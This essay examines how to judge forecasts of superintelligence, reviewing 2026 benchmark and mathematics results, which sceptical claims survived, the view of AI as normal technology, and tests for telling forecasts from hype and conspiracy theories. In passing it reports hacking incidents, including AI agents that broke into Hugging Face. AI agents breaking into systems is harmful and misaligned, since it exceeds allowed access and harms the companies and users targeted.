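An honest forecaster's predicted date can keep moving back even when their view hasn't changed, though this can look like an excuse. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that superintelligence arrives. Their median date is then about 6.6 years away, since 0.9^6.6 is roughly 0.5. If a year passes without it and they learn nothing else, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved back a year. But if 10 percent were right, there would be only a 12 percent chance of going twenty years without superintelligence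 (0.9²⁰), so by then they should have lowered their annual estimate.

It is therefore better to track a forecaster's probability for a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. New evidence should sometimes raise it and sometimes lower it. Heaven describes believers who postponed their dates after GPT-5, but in 2026 many forecasters moved theirs earlier again, after AI had improved faster than they expected. People should react to evidence this way, unlike the members of the Arizona group, who learned nothing from a death.

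Checking a forecast still requires agreement on what to measure. *AI 2027* seems either ahead of schedule or far behind, depending on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), which would put the acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The scenario's lengths are 111 times those OpenAI found in its own daily work and 114 times Google's.

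Both results can be correct, since models can improve quickly on tests and still struggle with messy work inside a company. But anyone who wants *AI 2027* to be right, or wrong, can pick whichever measure supports that view after the results are in. Forecasters can prevent this by naming the measure and who will judge the result in advance.

In July 2026, Anthropic's safety policy defined a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, AI capabilities must be advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic wrote the threshold to guide its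 precautions, not to make a prediction, but it gave outsiders a specific claim to debate.

### Which sceptical claims held up

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers in early 2025 thought talk of machines soon surpassing humans was marketing spin. AI then improved quickly on nearly everything researchers could measure. METR's main measure is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

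ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70 percent on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

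Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. The Decoder reported that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction.

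These results affect the sceptics' claims of 2025 in different ways:

| Claim in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's reception may be a sign that language models can't lead to AGI (Heaven) | Mostly overtaken, because progress sped up afterwards |
| AI can't create, only remix what people have made (scholars cited by AI Now Institute) | Overtaken, at least in mathematics |
| Scaling up current methods is unlikely to produce AGI (76 percent of AI researchers in a survey cited by AI Now Institute) | Unsettled, since training methods have changed too and people disagree on what counts as AGI |
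| Exam-style tests measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions (AI Now Institute) | Still a fair criticism, though AI now also solves problems nobody had solved |
| AGI has no agreed definition (Heaven, AI Now Institute) | Still true |

Some scepticism from 2026 is out of date as well. Around September, Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？* (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition) that the summer's mathematical results were less original than they looked. That is hard to maintain after the Unique Games proof. They had a stronger case that the hacking incidents were a failure of security, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts the blame from a company to its product. But a company's failure to secure its own tests is a reason to worry more about powerful AI.

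The most important claim that still holds is that AI does much better when somebody can check the answer. A proof is either valid or not, and companies can train models on millions of such problems. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Superintelligence would have to be better than the best humans at this kind of judgement too. METR saw improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last, but nobody can work out from a trend in software tasks when it will end.

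The progress of 2026 therefore makes it reasonable to expect superintelligence soon, though it is not certain. Vallor's statement to Heaven in 2025 that "we really don't have any evidence for it" is no longer tenable.

### Rapid progress, slow change

A person can accept all these results and still doubt that AI will transform the world within a few years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt.

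Kapoor and colleagues describe four possible positions, based on whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, since they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and say that few people do.

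Medicine is their main example. Even if an AI discovered promising drugs in an afternoon, clinical trials would still take years. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases may overlook the trials, while a sceptic may think they settle the argument. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask whether regulators could speed up the trials without making them less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI disappointing people. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. After GPT-5 came out, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers won over by its poor reception might have misunderstood their thesis. The progress of 2026 did much more damage to arguments that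 relied on GPT-5 than to theirs.

They also test the claim that AI will soon automate its own development. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, and they report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. They ran the experiment in the summer, before the latest models came out, and plan to repeat it regularly.

The argument from slow institutions works best for benefits that need permission, such as a new drug, and less well for harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a regulator's approval or a customer. AI research is also an exception, because a company can use its own models the day they are ready, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is already benefiting greatly from doing so. To limit harm, Kapoor and colleagues propose making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. But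 resilience also depends on institutions, which are slow to act.

Whatever its weaknesses, their position shows that people can reject the idea of an imminent transformation without accusing anyone of a plot or comparing believers to a cult.

### How to tell a forecast, hype and a conspiracy theory apart

A simple test for a conspiracy theory is whether the claim depends on a secret plot. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" could be true even if everyone at every AI company is honest, whereas "OpenAI has had superintelligence since 2023" could be true only if many people were hiding it. The test doesn't show whether a claim is true, but a claim that depends on a plot also needs evidence of the plot.

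Telling a forecast from hype takes a few more questions:

| Question | Forecast | Hype | Conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is supposed to happen, and when? | A defined event, with a date or a probability | Something vast but vague, usually soon | Often nothing, because the claim is about what is happening already |
| What evidence would lower the speaker's confidence? | They can name it in advance | They rarely mention any | Good theorists can name it, and bad ones count all evidence as support |
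| What does the claim rest on? | Trends, tests and stated assumptions | A few impressive examples | Evidence of secret coordination, or only a motive |
| What happened to the speaker's earlier claims? | Anyone can look them up and score them | New claims replace them | The plot grows to explain the failures |

The same person can make all three kinds of claim, so it is better to classify claims than people. Altman's remark about the singularity is hype, because he gave no measure that could prove it wrong. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much easier to check, if the company says beforehand what would count as one. A post claiming that OpenAI already has such a researcher and is hiding it would be a conspiracy theory.

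The hardest cases involve a small secret and a large public claim. An unnamed executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if it were any further off. If several companies had privately agreed to give false dates for that reason, that would be a real conspiracy. If each executive simply picks the most attractive date they can defend, the dates are hype. Investigators could tell the difference by comparing the dates executives gave recruits with the dates in their own plans, since a company that expects AGI within a year would be unlikely to sign a ten-year lease on ordinary offices.
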